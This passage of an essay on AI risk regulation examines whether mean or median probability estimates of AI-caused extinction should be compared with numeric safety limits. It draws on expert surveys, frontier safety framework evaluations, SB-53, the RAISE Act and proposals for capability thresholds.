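| Estimate | Median | Mean | Against 0.0075% | Against 0.75% | Against 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 10% | 18.3% | both above | both above | both above |
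| AI researchers, October 2023: same outcome | 5% | 16.2% | both above | both above | only the mean above |
| Summit attendees, 2026: extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% | both above | both above | both above |
| Bates's respondents, answers mixed: permanent disempowerment by AGI, if someone builds it | just under 3% | about 9.6% | both above | both above | only the mean above |
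| Invented log-uniform belief: extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.032% | 0.87% | both above | only the mean above | both below |

For the surveys, the choice between mean and median matters only at thresholds of several percent or more. It would decide whether the risk passes a threshold between 5% and 16.2% for the researchers surveyed in 2023, or between about 3% and 9.6% for Bates's respondents. Nobody uses a public safety limit that high.

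A 5% risk with no end date would stay below the UK's "unacceptable" level of 1 in 10,000 per year if it were spread evenly over more than about 500 years. But the researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a median of at least 5% when asked about only the next 100 years, which averages about 0.05% per year, or five times that level.

The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament are an exception to the pattern. Their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, which is in the middle region, between 0.0075% and 0.75%. Their mean could easily be above 0.75%, since a single answer of 70% among the 88 would be enough. The AI experts' median of 3% was above both levels.

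The timing of the risk also matters. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.03% by 2050 to 0.38% by 2100, which suggests a risk of about 0.007% per year in the second half of the century, within the limit of 0.01%. This is a rough estimate, because the difference between two medians isn't the median of the differences. If all of the 0.38% fell within a single decade, the yearly risk would be nearly four times the limit.

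When limits are strict, the choice of statistic matters most for people who are confident that AI is safe. The company with the one-in-a-million safety argument has a median well below the 0.0075% limit, but its mean of 0.1% is about 13 times too high. If the risk is 10% when the argument is wrong, the company can pass on the mean only by showing that the chance of an error is below about 1 in 1,350. It would pass on the median even if that chance were 49%. If the chance were 10%, the median would be in the "broadly acceptable" region and the mean, at 1%, would be in the "unacceptable" region.

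### The lack of numeric limits for AI

Numeric limits for AI itself are scarce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One group of criteria assessed whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. All twelve scored below 25% on this group, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

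If a policy says only that risk must be "acceptable", a company can defend almost any estimate, and choosing between the mean and the median is one of many ways to do so. California's law SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures define how severe an event must be to count as catastrophic, but the laws set no maximum probability that a mean or median estimate could be compared with.

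Several research proposals deliberately don't specify a risk threshold. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with tolerance thresholds set in advance. They leave the thresholds to policymakers because the right level depends on how much risk a society wants to accept. Koessler and colleagues explain how to define a threshold without proposing one, and argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose it.

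Economic theory can be used to derive an acceptable level of risk from the benefits of AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The planner would spend a great deal to reduce the risk, and might give up transformative AI altogether if the risk couldn't be brought to zero. The paper finds that this holds under realistic risk aversion and can change only if human welfare can rise without limit, because the gains from extreme abundance could then outweigh the loss from extinction.

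A much simpler calculation than the paper's shows where a tolerance of this kind comes from and which statistic belongs with it. Let the value of a future without transformative AI be 1. If people build it and avoid catastrophe, the future is worth $1 + g$, and if they go extinct, it is worth 0. With a probability of extinction $p$, building is worthwhile if $(1-p)(1+g) > 1$, or

$$p < \frac{g}{1+g}$$

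If AI would make the future 10% better, the tolerable risk is 9.1%. If it would double the value of the future, the tolerable risk is 50%, and as the gain $g$ grows without limit, the tolerable risk approaches 100%. If human welfare has a maximum, so does $g$, and therefore so does the tolerable risk.

When the planner is unsure of $p$, the expected value of building is the average of $(1-p_i)(1+g)$ over the hypotheses. This average depends on the $p_i$ only through their mean, so a tolerance derived this way is a limit on the mean. Suppose the planner treats permanent disempowerment as being as bad as extinction and adopts the distribution from Bates's survey. With $g$ at 10%, the mean of 9.6% is slightly above the tolerance, so the planner should not build. A planner who used the median of just under 3% would build, even though the expected value of building is about 0.6% lower than that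 of not building.

### How proposals for AI handle uncertainty

Most proposals require thresholds to account for uncertainty. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. They generally agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty and that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking. They also worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. They reached no consensus on how to justify any particular threshold.

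The usual way to account for uncertainty is a margin of safety, setting the threshold below the level of risk one would accept. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend adequate margins and advise erring on the side of safety when data are limited. They note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may suggest a very broad range instead of a single figure clearly above or below a threshold. Koessler and colleagues would make the margin larger when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse.

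But a fixed margin can't replace the mean. Someone who compares the median with a threshold would need a margin equal to the ratio of mean to median to reach the same decision as someone who uses the mean. For log-uniform beliefs, that ratio rose from 2.5 to 47 as the range widened from two orders of magnitude to five, so a tenfold margin would be too strict for the narrowest range and too lax for the widest. The mean already adjusts for the width of the uncertainty. A regulator might still want to add a margin, for example because they think an undetected catastrophe is worse than a needless delay, or because they distrust the assessor's upper bound.

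Koessler and colleagues write that a threshold can take the form of an expected value or of a set of limits for harms of different sizes. The second form seems to be much more common among regulators, at least for deaths. Koessler and colleagues don't discuss whether to compare the mean or the median of an uncertain probability with the threshold. The staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose safety goals refer to the mean, had to settle that question separately.

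Their main recommendation is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, which are abilities of an AI system that trigger extra safety measures, because companies can test for abilities more reliably than they can estimate risks. But the choice of statistic still affects where the capability threshold falls. Suppose the median risk is 0.001% for a system at the lowest level of some ability and ten times higher at each further level, while the mean is always 27 times the median. With a limit of 0.5%, the mean exceeds it at the third level, where it is 2.7%, and the median exceeds it at the fourth, where it is 1%. A company that used the median would introduce the extra safety measures one level later, and readers could not tell why from its published capability threshold.

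For risks that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the increase that AI causes. Here the median can give two different answers. Suppose three hypotheses are equally credible:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the AI system | 1% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Risk with the AI system | 4% | 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
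| Increase (percentage points) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The median risk rises by one percentage point, but the median increase is zero. If the limit on the increase is half a point, the system fails when the assessor subtracts the medians and passes when they take the median of the increases. With means, both methods give an increase of one point.

To stop companies from producing artificially low estimates, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require them to split a risk into several events and give each event to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much AI helps with ideas for a weapon, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the pathogen. The assessors would not see the final figure, so they would find it harder to aim for a particular result.

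Splitting the estimate could also lower it, because assessors who judge each event in isolation ignore any links between the events. If five assessors each give one event a 50% probability, multiplying their answers gives 3.1%. But if one unknown fact makes all five events 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and these three cases are equally probable, the mean probability that all five events happen is 20.7%. With a limit of 10%, the method intended to prevent underestimates would then accept a risk that is above the limit.

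Anterola and colleagues make the most definite choice, arguing that thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons should rest on expected harm so that outsiders can compare and audit companies' policies. For each way of attacking, they multiply the attempts per year, the probability of success and the harm from a successful attack, much as the SaferAI models of cyberattacks do. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI and add up the differences. They then adjust the total for how the company releases the model, since a model that anyone can download and modify may enable more harm than one behind a controlled interface.

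Expected harm is a mean, but multiplying estimates of three uncertain quantities gives that mean only if each estimate is a mean and the quantities are independent. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they neglect correlation between the stages of an attack. An assessor who multiplies medians gets a result closer to the median harm, which could be several times lower than the mean. A company that reports "expected harm" may therefore not have reported a mean.

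The choice between mean and median may matter less for cybercrime than for extinction because the evidence is better. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A lognormal distribution with that interval has a mean only 1.3 times its median. Their figures for the effect of AI are much less certain, and they call these figures illustrative. They conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is still too thin to support any numeric threshold. For AI that automates AI research, they propose a threshold based on how much AI progress speeds up instead of on expected harm.

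Some companies' policies already use similar language. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold, which refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale". That wording suggests a mean, but the threshold gives no number to compare it with.

Another approach avoids the choice by not using probabilities for the worst outcomes. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements. For example, an engineer might have to show that a reactor survives a specified accident, however unlikely the accident is, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's mean or median. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but the opacity of current systems makes firm guarantees difficult, so they call for research into systems that people can prove are safe.

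Until such guarantees exist, a regulator could use an upper percentile to trigger further scrutiny and the mean to make the final decision. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or the regulator, or to carry out more thorough tests, without necessarily stopping the project. An upper percentile suits that purpose because it shows whether a high risk is still credible.

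With a limit of 1%, the log-uniform assessor's mean of 0.87% passes, but the 95th percentile of 5.6% would trigger more tests. Suppose the tests could show for certain whether the risk is above or below 1%. There is an 80% chance that they would show it is below, which would reduce the mean to 0.11%, and a 20% chance that they would show it is above, which would raise the mean to 3.9% and reverse the decision. A regulator who looked only at the mean would approve the project without running the tests.
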